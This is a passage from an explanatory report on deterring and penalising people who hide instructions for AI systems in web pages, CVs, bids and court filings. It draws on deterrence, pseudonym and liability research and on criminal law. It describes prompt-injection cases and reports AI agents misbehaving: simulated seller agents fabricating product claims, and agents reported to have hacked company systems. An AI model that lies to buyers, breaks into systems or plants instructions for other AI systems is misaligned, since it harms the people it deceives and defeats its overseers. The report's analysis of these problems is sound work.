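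Microsoft's researchers reviewed links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 of these prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. A free tool called CiteMET made the trick as easy as installing a plugin. How well the prompts worked varied between assistants and over time.

A business whose name is in the prompt can be identified, and it has customers and a reputation to lose. But Microsoft withheld the companies' names, which spared them publicity that might have deterred others.

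The sample does not show that most manipulators are this easy to find. Microsoft was looking for cases of promotion, and somebody spreading a rumour about a rival has no reason to give a name. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* reports that Google's researchers searched billions of public web pages for known attacks on AI systems and mostly found individual website authors who seemed to be running experiments or pranks. They also found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

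The company that benefits may not have written the text. A marketing agency may have added it without asking, as probably happened with the report on bank deposits that Turrin examined, or a competitor may have planted it to get the company into trouble. An investigator can still question the named company, which can usually say who built its website.

### When better detection weakens deterrence

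Sometimes an institution has several suspects and cannot tell which is responsible. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) modelled this problem for cyberattacks between states in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*. After a possible attack, the defender receives a clue that may indicate an attack that never happened, fail to reveal a real one, or point to the wrong attacker. The defender gains from punishing the guilty and loses from punishing the innocent, so it punishes a suspect only when it is sure enough of their guilt.

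In this model, when one suspect becomes more aggressive, it draws suspicion away from all the others. If one marketing agency starts planting more pages, the search service becomes more likely to blame it for any ambiguous page and less likely to suspect other agencies. Those agencies then have less to fear and plant more pages too, even if the agencies never communicate. Wolitzky told MIT News that a country whose first instinct is to blame Russia and China gives North Korea and Iran "impunity".

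The same process can make better detection harmful. Baliga and colleagues give an example with three countries, and its numbers also work for a search service and two agencies, A and B. Each week there is an equal chance that A has an opportunity to plant a page, that B has one, or that neither does. The service punishes an agency only if it is more than 75% sure of its guilt. It then replaces its scanner with one that never misses A's pages:

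| | Scanner misses the page | Clues point to A | Clues point to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's pages, old scanner | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| A's pages, new scanner | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B's pages, either scanner | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With the old scanner, the threat of punishment limits A to taking 80% of its opportunities and B to taking 50%. When the clues point to B, B is certainly guilty. When they point to A, A is guilty 76% of the time, which is just enough for the service to act.

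The new scanner catches all of A's pages, but a third of them look like B's work. If the agencies behaved as before, B would be guilty in only 38% of the cases that pointed to it, so the service stops punishing B. B then plants a page at every opportunity. Some of B's pages look like A's, so the chance that A is guilty when the clues point to it falls from 76% to 62%, and the service has to stop punishing A as well. Both agencies end up planting a page whenever they can.

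Better detection can weaken deterrence when the additional pages it finds are hard to attribute. It strengthens deterrence if the service can identify who planted those pages, or if it detects more of everyone's pages without making the clues less reliable. Fewer false alarms also help. But improving a clue that is already good enough to justify punishment can weaken deterrence. If the service learns that an agency often leaves a particular comment in its code, the agency will seem less likely to have planted a page without that comment.

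Under the model's assumptions, an attack is worth the same to the attacker whether or not the defender detects it. But a search service can remove most of the value of planted pages by deleting them, even if it doesn't know who made them. So the new scanner would still be worth having, as long as the service used it mainly to delete pages.

Baliga and colleagues find that the defender does better by committing to a punishment policy in advance. Under the best policy, the defender may punish less when the evidence is especially ambiguous, and concentrates on the attackers who are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, add that a defender with imperfect attribution can sometimes deter attackers by signalling its ability to retaliate.

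Similar wording is a weak clue to who planted a page. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the AI instructions they collected from the web. The template on the most pages appeared on 373 hosts (roughly, websites), so many unrelated people had probably copied it. A manipulator can also deliberately imitate someone else. In Baliga and colleagues' model, the attackers most likely to be imitated are aggressive ones and those whose attacks are easiest to recognise.

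### Punishing the site instead of the person

Search engines avoid much of this problem by punishing websites. Under Google's spam policies, a site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results, whoever runs it. In the example at the start, not having to identify a person raises the certainty of punishment from about 2% to 45%. Removing a site worth $2,500 to its owner then has the same expected cost as the $50,000 personal penalty.

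The policies ban many tricks, including white text on a white background, and now mention attempts to manipulate AI answers. PPC Land dates that change to 15 May 2026 and notes that it only clarified existing rules. Ticong (2026) reports in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* that a BBC investigation found misleading web content could influence Google's AI Overviews and other major chatbots, so a rule against manipulation evidently does not stop all of it.

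In 2020, Google sent 2.9 million notices of these penalties, which human reviewers impose, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Sent 2.9 Million Manual Webspam Actions In 2020* (2021). That was fewer than in earlier years because Google's software had caught more spam automatically. The penalties can also be severe. Search Engine Roundtable's *Sites Hit By March 2024 Pure Spam Manual Actions Not Recovering* (2024) reports that in March 2024 a search consultant tracked 1,000 sites that Google had removed for spam, and none had recovered two weeks later. Removing a spam site also protects search results, even if it deters nobody.

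The main risk is punishing a site's owner for something another person did. Khodayari and colleagues checked 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 12,075 instructions to AI systems, on 285 hosts. They sorted the instructions by who had added them:

| Who added the instruction | Share of instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 80.6% | 179 |
| Outside contributors, such as companies posting job advertisements | 17.6% | 25 |
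| Users, in comments and forums | 1.8% | 81 |

A penalty on the site would punish the right party for four-fifths of the instructions. But at 106 of the 285 hosts (37%), it would punish an operator who had not added them. Google acknowledges that owners are often unaware of spam that users post. A service could reasonably tell the owner first, and penalise the whole site only if the owner leaves the text there.

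Many of these instructions were also defensive. In the full collection, which included two further sources, Khodayari and colleagues counted about 4,000 instructions meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 meant to identify AI bots, and 1,500 meant to manipulate reputations. A penalty for manipulation should treat an owner who tries to stop AI companies from copying articles differently from one who tries to rig a recommendation.

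Other manipulators use a good site's reputation. A medical website might host somebody else's page about the best casinos, which then ranks higher than it would on its own. Google may penalise such pages in most of the world, but in the European Economic Area it may instead rank them separately from the rest of the site. This removes the unfair advantage and does less damage than a penalty if Google has misjudged the page.

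A manipulator who loses one site can start another. Google's policies forbid creating new sites to keep breaking the rules, but Google can enforce this only if it can tell that the same person is behind both sites, which is again the problem of attribution.

### Why a new identity has to cost something

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) model communities whose members can change their names for free. Members meet in random pairs, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 each, two cheats earn nothing, and a cheat who meets a cooperator gains 2 while the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see what each name has done before.

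Cooperation is easy to maintain when people cannot change their names, because members can refuse to cooperate with anyone who has just cheated. But if people can easily take new names, a cheater can return under a new one and look like an honest newcomer. Members could respond to any cheating by refusing to cooperate with everybody, but a single mistake or malicious person would then end cooperation throughout the community.

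The practical solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Newcomers cooperate while established members sometimes take advantage of them, so starting again is never worthwhile. This is unfair to honest newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does significantly better in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes. If a share *α* of members leaves each round and newcomers replace them, the highest average payoff is about

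1 − *α* / (2 − *α*)

compared with 1 under full cooperation. With a tenth of members leaving each round, the loss is about 5%, and with a fifth it is 11%. Distrusting newcomers therefore costs most in places that attract a lot of them, which includes much of the web.

The dues also have to be large enough to deter manipulation. If a planted page earns its author $1,000 and the service removes the author's site 45% of the time, replacing a site has to cost about $2,200 in money, work and lost ranking to deter the author.

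### What honest users pay

Institutions can raise the cost of a new identity in several ways, and honest people bear part of it each time.

| Remedy | Effect on manipulators | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified legal identity | A banned person needs false or borrowed documents to return | Loss of privacy, and danger for some |
| Entry fee | Every new identity costs money | Excludes people who cannot afford it |
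| Deposit | Cheats lose the money | Ties up money, which a false accusation could take |
| Reputation that takes time to build | A new identity has little influence | Good newcomers have to wait |
| One pseudonym per person | A banned person cannot get another | A mistaken ban is very hard to escape |

Verifying identity helps most with attribution, but Friedman and Resnick list people with good reasons to avoid it, including whistleblowers, political dissidents and people with stigmatised illnesses. An online support group for people with AIDS could not function if members had to use their real names. *Let's verify real people, not real names* (2015) describes digital rights groups' campaign against Facebook's real-name policy, but accepts Facebook's point that people often abuse anonymity.

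An entry fee high enough to stop a rich manipulator may be far too high for everyone else. In Friedman and Resnick's illustration, a dollar matters a hundred times more to poor members than to wealthy ones, so any fee large enough to deter the wealthy keeps the poor out. A deposit is fairer, because honest people eventually get it back, and it gives the institution something to take from a manipulator with no other assets. But someone has to decide who forfeits the money, and users have to trust that decision.

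Honest users can build a reputation slowly without paying, but manipulators can buy one. A commentary in the Press Herald puts the price of a verified social media account created in 2009 at about $900, and compares posting from one to putting down a deposit of that size. Google bans a similar trade in expired web addresses, and gives the example of casino content on a former elementary school's site. A service can weaken this trade by resetting a site's reputation when its owner and subject change, although that would also hurt an honest buyer.

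Ford and Strauss argue that easily discarded online identities do much more harm than anonymity itself. They propose giving each person one lasting pseudonym, which they would get by attending a gathering in person. But attending takes time, and a dissident may not want to be seen there.

Friedman and Resnick suggest doing this electronically, through an intermediary that would check each person's identity and certify one pseudonym for each community without seeing the pseudonym. They compare it to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which transfers the signature to the letter. This would let whistleblowers speak without giving their names while keeping banned manipulators from returning under new pseudonyms. It would be the best of these remedies for a discussion forum or marketplace. It is less useful for the open web, where a search service reads millions of sites whose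 owners never registered with it.

### A penalty based on complaints

Online marketplaces register their sellers, but they often cannot check whether a seller's claims are true. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a penalty for this situation in a simulated market with AI agents as sellers. The agents wrote listings for products from real catalogues. Each saw only some of a product's true features and competed with rivals selling similar goods. Even when the researchers told the agents to be honest, competitive pressure led to fabrication rates of 63% to 80%.

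The simulated marketplace never saw the truth, only buyers' complaints, and some satisfied buyers complained by mistake. After each round, it reduced a seller's rating by

*c* × (1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*)

Here *D* is the complaint rate, *τ* is an allowance for mistaken complaints, *c* sets the overall severity, and *r* is the seller's current rating, from 0 to 1. *λ* makes the penalty harsher for highly rated sellers, because buyers tend to question their claims less. With the study's *λ* of about 3.6, a seller with a perfect rating loses 4.6 times as much as one with a rating near zero for the same excess complaints.

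Honest sellers kept all their sales under the allowance, compared with between 89% and 96% under the other penalties the researchers tried. Dishonest sellers lost customers as their ratings fell, so buyers were better off too.

But the penalty alone barely changed how much the agents lied. They became more honest only when software also gave them a note after their rating fell, suggesting that they reconsider what might have caused the drop. When the note stayed in the agents' memory, the fabrication rate fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A real marketplace could send sellers a similar message, but it could not make another company's agent act on it. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may connect lost sales with their own lies without a reminder.

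Noisy complaints eventually defeat this penalty. A calculating liar can lie just enough to keep the complaint rate at the allowance, which the study set at 1.5 times the rate of mistaken complaints. If *m* is that rate and *d* is the chance that a misled buyer complains, the share of claims the liar can safely invent is

0.5*m* / (*d* − *m*)

When 30% of misled buyers complain, this gives:

| Satisfied buyers who complain by mistake | Claims a liar can safely invent |
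|---|---|
| 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 15% | 50% |
| 20% | 100% |

The penalty fails completely once misled buyers are no more than 1.5 times as likely to complain as satisfied ones. Having fewer complaints from misled buyers or more mistaken complaints is much less serious when only one of these problems occurs. On a scale where 1 would mean misleading every buyer, Yang and colleagues report that the worst-case liar causes harm of 0.023 under the original conditions, 0.088 if only 30% of misled buyers complain, and 0.125 if mistaken complaints quadruple to 20%. Rivals could deliberately make complaints less reliable by filing false ones, so a marketplace should accept complaints only from people who bought the product.

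The simulation also leaves out sellers who abandon a damaged account and register again. To stop this, a marketplace would have to give newcomers a low starting rating or require a deposit.

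## What if the manipulator has too little to lose?

A marketplace that requires a deposit can keep it if a newcomer is dishonest. Other institutions may know who manipulated them but find that the person has nothing they can take.

### A limit on every fine

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because either would take everything they own. In general, a person who can lose at most *W* ignores any part of a fine above *W*. The institution can then deter manipulation only if

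*p* × min(*F*, *W*) ≥ *s* × *b* − *c*

where min(*F*, *W*) is the smaller of the fine and what the person can lose.

The building firm in the earlier example expected to gain $29,500 by hiding an instruction in its bid. If the firm has only $5,000, it can lose no more than that, so it will go ahead even if punishment is certain, whether the fine is $5,000 or $5 million. To deter it, hardening would have to cut the instruction's chance of success from 30% to 5.5% if the client punishes every attempt, to 3% if it punishes half of them, and to 1.1% if it punishes one in eight.

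Being unable to pay is a different problem from being hard to catch, although Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that earlier writers used the same terms for both. If a client rarely catches a rich bidder, it can compensate with a larger fine, as Becker proposed. A poor bidder can't pay a larger fine, so the client has to find some other penalty or make the manipulation fail.

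Several kinds of manipulator have little to lose:

| Manipulator | Why a fine may not work | What they can still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Poor litigant without a lawyer | Has no money and no licence to practise law | The case, or the right to file electronically |
| One-off job applicant | The employer cannot fine them, and they may never apply again | The application |
| Schoolchild who tries to fool an AI grader | Has no money | Marks |
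| Company set up for a single bid | Its owners can leave it empty and start another | The contract |
| Disbarred lawyer or banned author | Has already lost the licence or the access | Money, or their freedom if they committed a crime |

Most people in these positions are honest, and few have so little to lose that no institution can penalize them effectively. A court, unlike a conference, can often take part of a person's future wages, so a litigant with no savings but a steady job still has something to lose.

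### Taking back the gain and taking away access

The calculation for the building firm assumed that it keeps the contract after getting caught. If the client cancels the contract, the firm loses its profit as well as its $5,000, and this works however poor the firm is. The client can also ban the firm from future bids. Suppose the firm expects to earn $30,000 from bidding over the next three years. The certainty needed to deter it is then:

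| What the firm loses if caught | 30% chance of success | 10% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | Impossible | Impossible |
| $5,000 and the contract | 84% | 63% |
| $5,000 and three years of bidding | 84% | 27% |
| All of these | 45% | 21% |

Cancelling the contract works only if the client discovers the manipulation before the firm has spent the profit. Similarly, an employer can dismiss someone who lied to get a job but can't recover the months of work a better candidate would have done.

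A ban works only if the person values future access and can't return under another name. Researchers usually meet both conditions, which is why ICML could threaten unpaid reviewers with the rejection of their own papers. A company set up for a single bid doesn't need future access, and its owners can return under another name, so the client would have to ban them as well.

A permanent ban also leaves the institution with no further penalty to threaten, whereas an author serving a long suspension can still lose the chance to return.

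### Prison

People without money can still lose their freedom, and Shavell accepts that fear of prison may influence people who wouldn't change their behaviour to protect their assets. But only a state can imprison people, and prosecutors must first prove a crime. That is realistic for a large loan obtained with forged payslips, but not for white text in a CV, where a prison sentence would be far out of proportion to the offence even if prosecutors could prove one.

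The threat of jail can also reveal who is unable to pay. Some of the debtors in Nagin's review paid their fines only when threatened with jail, so they could evidently find the money. But anyone who had none would go to jail for being poor, so a court should examine a person's finances before threatening jail.

### Deposits and insurance

A deposit saves the institution from having to chase a manipulator for money, but it doesn't always increase what the manipulator can lose. If the building firm pays the deposit out of its own $5,000, it still has only $5,000 at stake. The stake grows only if the firm's owners add money of their own that the client could not otherwise reach. Suppose hardening has cut the chance of success to 10% and the client punishes half of all attempts. Deterring the firm then takes $19,000 at stake, so the owners would have to add $14,000.

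Honest bidders have to find that money too. Shavell raises this objection to any rule that people must own a minimum amount before they do something risky. In his example, a chemical plant could cause millions of dollars of damage, but accidents are so rare that the average loss is about $100,000. Requiring owners to have $2 million would exclude some people who could easily cover the average loss and might have run the plant safely. Shavell (2005) again warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such rules may shut out people with few assets.

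Deposits also give the institution a reason to make accusations if it keeps the forfeited money. It can avoid this conflict of interest by letting an outside body decide disputed cases and giving the money to somebody else.

Insurance could cover harm that a person can't afford to pay for, but people with few assets have little reason to buy it. If someone with $30,000 insures against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium covers losses they would never have had to pay. Governments can make insurance compulsory, as many do for drivers. Shavell finds that compulsory insurance leads people to take proper care if insurers can see how careful they are and set premiums accordingly. If insurers can't see how careful people are, people may take less care than they would without insurance, because their own savings are no longer at risk.

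Insurance makes deliberate manipulation harder to deter, because a policy that paid the building firm's fine would remove the penalty. It suits careless firms better, such as one that lets software write and submit its bids without checking them. An insurer could charge that firm less if it scans its outgoing files.

### Making someone else responsible

The law often makes one party pay for another's wrongdoing. Employers may have to pay for what their employees do, and parents for what their children do. A court can sometimes also "pierce the corporate veil", making a company's shareholders pay its debts. Shavell explains that this kind of liability reduces risk to the extent that the party made to pay has assets at stake and can control whoever causes the harm.

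If the building firm is a subsidiary of a company worth $1 million, and a court makes the parent pay, the original $50,000 fine has its full effect again. The client still needs a 59% chance of punishing the firm, but that is at least possible. The parent can also order its subsidiary to scan every bid, which takes much less effort than investigating a bid afterwards.

Companies may try to avoid this liability by hiring contractors with no assets. A company that pays a small agency to improve its ranking in AI search results may prefer not to know how the agency does it. If the company is responsible for what the agency plants on its behalf, it has a reason to ask. Parents have less control over a teenager than a company has over its contractor, since few can inspect homework for hidden white text. A school would do better to have the pupil repeat the assignment under supervision than to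 fine the parents.

Gatekeepers offer another way to stop manipulation by people who have nothing to lose. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) asks when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but might be able to prevent the misconduct, such as lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud. In AI-assisted hiring, a recruitment agency that forwards CVs could be a gatekeeper. An applicant with no money may not care about a ban, but the agency cares about losing the employer's business.

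Holding gatekeepers liable works best when they can check easily. Scanning for hidden text is so easy that an agency has no good excuse for forwarding it. An invented job is much harder to detect. If the agency had to pay for every lie it missed, it might refuse applicants with foreign degrees or unusual careers because their claims take longer to verify.

Gatekeepers may also not want the job. Gilson (1990) asks whether lawyers would agree to prevent abusive lawsuits and whether their clients would let them. A client who wants to hide an instruction could leave a careful lawyer for a careless one, so the duty has to apply to every lawyer. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* warns of the opposite danger, that badly designed rules can give private companies broad, unaccountable power to police others. An agency that quietly drops every applicant its scanner flags would be using that kind of power.

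Somebody who represents themselves in court has no lawyer to act as gatekeeper. The court has to check the files itself.

### Courts and jobs

The penalties most likely to influence people with no money can also hurt them the most. Barring a self-represented litigant from filing anything would prevent more hidden text in that person's filings, but might also let an employer keep wages it owes them. Requiring a $1,000 deposit from everyone without a lawyer would be no better, because an honest worker owed $3,000 may not have $1,000.

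A court can often restrict how someone files documents without closing the case, as the Connecticut judge did by requiring paper.

Hiring platforms should be at least as careful. A ban from software that thousands of employers use could keep an applicant out of a whole profession, and poor applicants are the least able to pay for a lawyer to contest a false accusation. Any ban should have an end date and a free appeal.

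The argument for harsher treatment is that leniency lets people with nothing to lose manipulate repeatedly, which harms honest rivals, many of whom are just as poor. This objection is serious if mild penalties are the only protection, but much weaker if the platform strips hidden text from every file and inspects the later applications of anyone it has caught. Those applicants can then keep looking for work but gain little by trying the same trick again.

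### AI agents that manipulate other AI systems

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, such as finding contracts and writing bids for them. If an agent hides an instruction for a client's AI system in a bid, nobody can fine the agent, because it owns nothing. Its developer can retrain it or switch it off, but that is hardening rather than a penalty. Any penalty has to fall on the person or company that built or deployed the agent.

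If the user asked for the hidden instruction, the agent was only a tool, and the institution should punish the user. The harder case is an agent that cheats without being asked, like the sellers in Yang and colleagues' simulated market. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes more serious misconduct outside simulations: 700 OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Google's Gemini hacked three companies during testing.

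Developers are often better placed than users to prevent unintended manipulation. Suppose an agent hides an instruction in one of every 10,000 job applications, and each case leads to a $1,000 fine. An applicant faces an expected fine of ten cents per application, too little to justify even a minute of checking. If the developer is fined instead, and its agent submits ten million applications, the developer can expect $1 million in fines and has good reason to fix the agent.

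The type of liability matters too, particularly for users with little money. Under strict liability, people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. Under a negligence rule, they pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a bidder has $1,000 and uses an agent that has a 5% chance of adding a hidden instruction that leads to a $10,000 fine. Checking the bid costs $30 in time and lowers the chance to 3%. Under strict liability, checking saves the bidder 2% of $1,000, or $20, so it isn't worth doing. Under a negligence rule, a bidder who checks can't be fined, so checking saves 5% of $1,000, or $50, which is more than the $30 it costs. Shavell shows that negligence rules can have this advantage whenever people can't pay for all the harm they cause. But a court has to decide what counts as reasonable care, which is difficult when agents change every few months.

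The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* identifies a problem with making an agent's user liable as an employer is for an employee. This kind of liability applies only if the employee committed a tort, which is a wrong that someone can sue over, and software with no legal duties cannot commit one. The institute would have the law recognise duties for the agents themselves. Another solution is to classify the conduct as if a person had done it. A July 2026 text of *The Frontier Act*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defines some of the risks it covers this way, including theft by false pretence. That might describe an agent that lies to get a loan, but probably not one that rigs a peer review.

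### Who would pay under the 2026 proposals?

American lawmakers have proposed several ways to assign responsibility. The broadest is in the draft SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The sponsors' outline also includes civil penalties and lets states adopt stronger rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that a separate draft, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable when agents hack, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models'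 actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

The main disagreement is over how to divide responsibility between developers and the people who use their models. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) points out that both influence what a model does, and that courts have few precedents for deciding who pays. The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) argues that this law is inadequate. Europe has a similar debate. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for liability rules there after the withdrawal of a proposed directive.

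If only developers are liable, users have less reason to supervise an agent or to choose a safe one. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026) proposes strict liability for developers when their models cause catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove that a model was defective, but it exempts the businesses and individuals who use the models. The institute's other proposal, the *Product Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026), lets courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, with shares that depend on how much each contributed to the harm. Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a Senate draft that would treat a deployer who intentionally misuses a system as its developer, which seems right for a user who tells an agent to cheat.

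Developers can be judgment-proof too. Shavell gives the example of a power company with $100 million in assets whose nuclear plant could cause billions in losses. A small AI company whose agents handle millions of transactions is in the same position. According to the National Law Review, the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let deployers ask a court to dismiss claims against them if the developer is available and solvent, but a victim could still pursue the deployer if the developer had gone bankrupt.

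Some critics of liability would offer developers an incentive instead. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes proposals to give companies immunity from lawsuits if they accept measures such as outside audits. In principle, this encourages companies to disclose problems they might otherwise hide. But it also removes the penalty for any harm the auditors miss, and an audit designed to find dangerous hacking may not test whether an agent pads a CV.

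Even the SAFE AI Act's broad wording may do little about ordinary manipulation. A firm that loses a contract to a rival's agent is a third party, but it would have to learn about the hidden instruction and might have to show that it would otherwise have won. Most of the Act's measures would also not take effect until 18 months after it became law. The client that ran the competition is better placed to act because it has the files and can find hidden text in them. It can also change its rules now to make bidders responsible for whatever their agents submit.

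## Do penalties reach manipulators in other countries?

A rule that makes bidders responsible for their agents also works against foreign bidders, as long as the client can impose the penalty itself. The client can reject a bid, cancel a contract or refuse future bids without a government's help. ICML could likewise reject reviewers' papers wherever the reviewers lived. But an institution depends on the authorities of at least two countries when the manipulator wants nothing more from it, or when the loss is large enough to justify a fine or prison.

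### From a complaint to a conviction

Suppose somebody abroad uses forged payslips to get a loan from a British lender. To extradite that person to Britain, the conduct has to be a crime in Britain, and usually in the other country as well, because countries rarely extradite people for something their own law allows. Lawyers call this requirement dual criminality, and it can be met even if the two countries have different names for the offence.

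British police also need evidence, but a foreign bank or email provider may hold the records that identify the borrower. The police generally can't order a foreign company to hand over its records, so they have to send a formal request through that company's government. This can take months, and the company may delete its login records in the meantime.

Finally, the other country has to extradite the suspect or prosecute the case itself. Some countries refuse to extradite their own citizens. Brazil, for example, does not extradite anyone who was Brazilian from birth. Local prosecutors can still bring a case, but they may have little interest in a crime whose only victim is a foreign lender.

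Each step between an attempt and a conviction lowers the certainty of punishment. Suppose the building firm in the earlier examples is abroad, and its client detects half of all attempts and traces half of those. Suppose also that the conduct is a crime in both countries in 80% of traced cases, that police get the evidence in half of those, and that a fifth of the remaining suspects are convicted. Only 2% of attempts would then lead to punishment, and the penalty would have to cost the firm about $1.5 million to outweigh its expected profit of $29,500.

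Prosecutors do pursue manipulators in other countries when the losses are large enough. Law360's *US Charges 3 Over $129M AI Scam Using Fake UK Lawyers* reports that in November 2026 American prosecutors charged three men with defrauding companies of $129 million by using AI to impersonate executives and British lawyers. One of the men faces extradition from London. Prosecutors are unlikely to seek extradition over white text hidden in a CV.

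### Is manipulating an AI system a crime?

America's main computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly punishes people who access a computer without permission. A job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV doesn't obviously do that, because the employer asked for the file and the employer's own software opens it.

In *Ignore Prior Instructions*, Khanna finds that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's subsections on obtaining information and on fraud are hard to apply to people who plant hidden instructions for AI systems. Under *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), people break the law if they enter part of a computer that is closed to them, but not if they misuse information they were allowed to see. Someone who plants a hidden instruction doesn't enter a closed part of the computer, and the AI system that follows it already has permission to access the parts it uses.

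In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, the law professor Kilovaty (2024) argues that some prompt injection does break the Act. He compares it to SQL injection, which the legal scholar Orin Kerr considers illegal, and treats the restrictions on a model's output as a gate. His examples are mostly of users who trick a chatbot into producing dangerous material, such as malicious code. His longer article, *Hacking Generative AI* (2025), would limit prosecution to harmful and dangerous injections. Even if courts accept his argument, it fits hiring badly, because a model that scores CVs is allowed to give a high score.

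A recent appeal ruling makes the access argument even harder to make. Perplexity's AI assistant can shop on Amazon for its users, although Amazon had told the company that its AI products were not welcome. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that in August the Ninth Circuit lifted an order against Perplexity because Amazon was unlikely to prove illegal access. The court reasoned that the assistant is a tool and that the user, whose browser communicates with Amazon, is the one accessing Amazon's computers. By the same reasoning, an employer that runs an AI system on a CV is accessing its own computer. But the court said it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and a differently designed system could lead to a different result.

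Another part of the Act doesn't require access and punishes anyone who knowingly transmits a "program, information, code, or command" and intentionally causes damage to a computer without authorisation. Khanna doubts that ordinary language falls into any of these categories, and thinks the AI system's own decisions may break the causal link between the text and the harm. But the word "information" seems broad enough to include almost any text. Ballard Spahr (2026) also points to a 1991 case in which an appeal court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program did damage without further direction from him. The fact that software caused the harm is therefore not necessarily a defence.

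Proving damage is probably harder. The Act defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems, and a judge may not count an inflated score. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) considers someone who fools a bank's AI system with an altered image. It suggests that prosecutors could argue that the image counts as code and the bank's loss as damage, and expects them to add a charge of wire fraud. Wire fraud means using electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property by deception. It doesn't require access or damage, so it fits a false loan application much better.

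In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritize Computer Fraud and Abuse Act cases against people who use AI to break into computers, according to Ballard Spahr. The order does not broaden the Act, and it concerns people who attack with AI, whereas a manipulator may use only a word processor.

Liability under Britain's Fraud Act 2006 depends on dishonesty rather than access. The Act applies to anyone who dishonestly makes a false representation, intending to gain money or property or to make somebody else lose it, even if the lie fails. It expressly covers representations submitted to a machine, even if no human is involved, so a borrower who lies to a lender's software can't avoid liability by arguing that no person was deceived.

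A hidden instruction is harder to prosecute under the Fraud Act, because "recommend this candidate" is a command, so it is neither true nor false. A prosecutor could argue that anyone who submits a document implies that it contains only what a reader can see, which is close to the premise the Connecticut judge relied on. A hidden list of skills the applicant doesn't have would be a false representation even without that argument.

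German law comes closest to describing a hidden instruction. Ordinary fraud there requires deceiving a person, so in 1986 Germany added the offence of computer fraud, now section 263a of its criminal code. It covers people who seek an unlawful financial benefit and cause a financial loss by influencing the result of data processing, whether with incorrect data or in some other unauthorised way. Attempts are also punishable. But a conference that accepts a weak paper doesn't lose money, so section 263a would probably not apply to the paper's author.

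| Conduct | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Fraud Act 2006 | German computer fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| False income in a loan application | Doubtful, but wire fraud fits | Yes | Yes, if the lender loses money or the borrower meant it to |
| Hidden instruction in a bid for a contract | Doubtful | Arguable | Probably, if it costs the client money |
| Hidden instruction in a CV | Doubtful | Arguable | Arguable, because the loss is harder to show |
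| Hidden instruction in a conference paper | Doubtful | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Courts could disagree with these readings of the statutes. The differences matter because extradition usually requires dual criminality, meaning that the conduct is a crime in both countries. If an American hides an instruction in a bid for a German contract, German prosecutors may have a good case under German law but still be unable to extradite the bidder.

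The gap is widest in ordinary business. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Prompt Injection Hacking* gives the example of a competitor who hides an instruction in a letter so that the recipient's AI system overlooks problems or reveals confidential information. The professional rules that restrain lawyers don't apply to the competitor. A broader criminal offence could cover such conduct, but it might also criminalise people who test AI systems for weaknesses. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) predicts that attacks involving false representations will become more relevant to research. A researcher who sends invented CVs to an employer's filter, for example, is making false representations.

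### Two treaties

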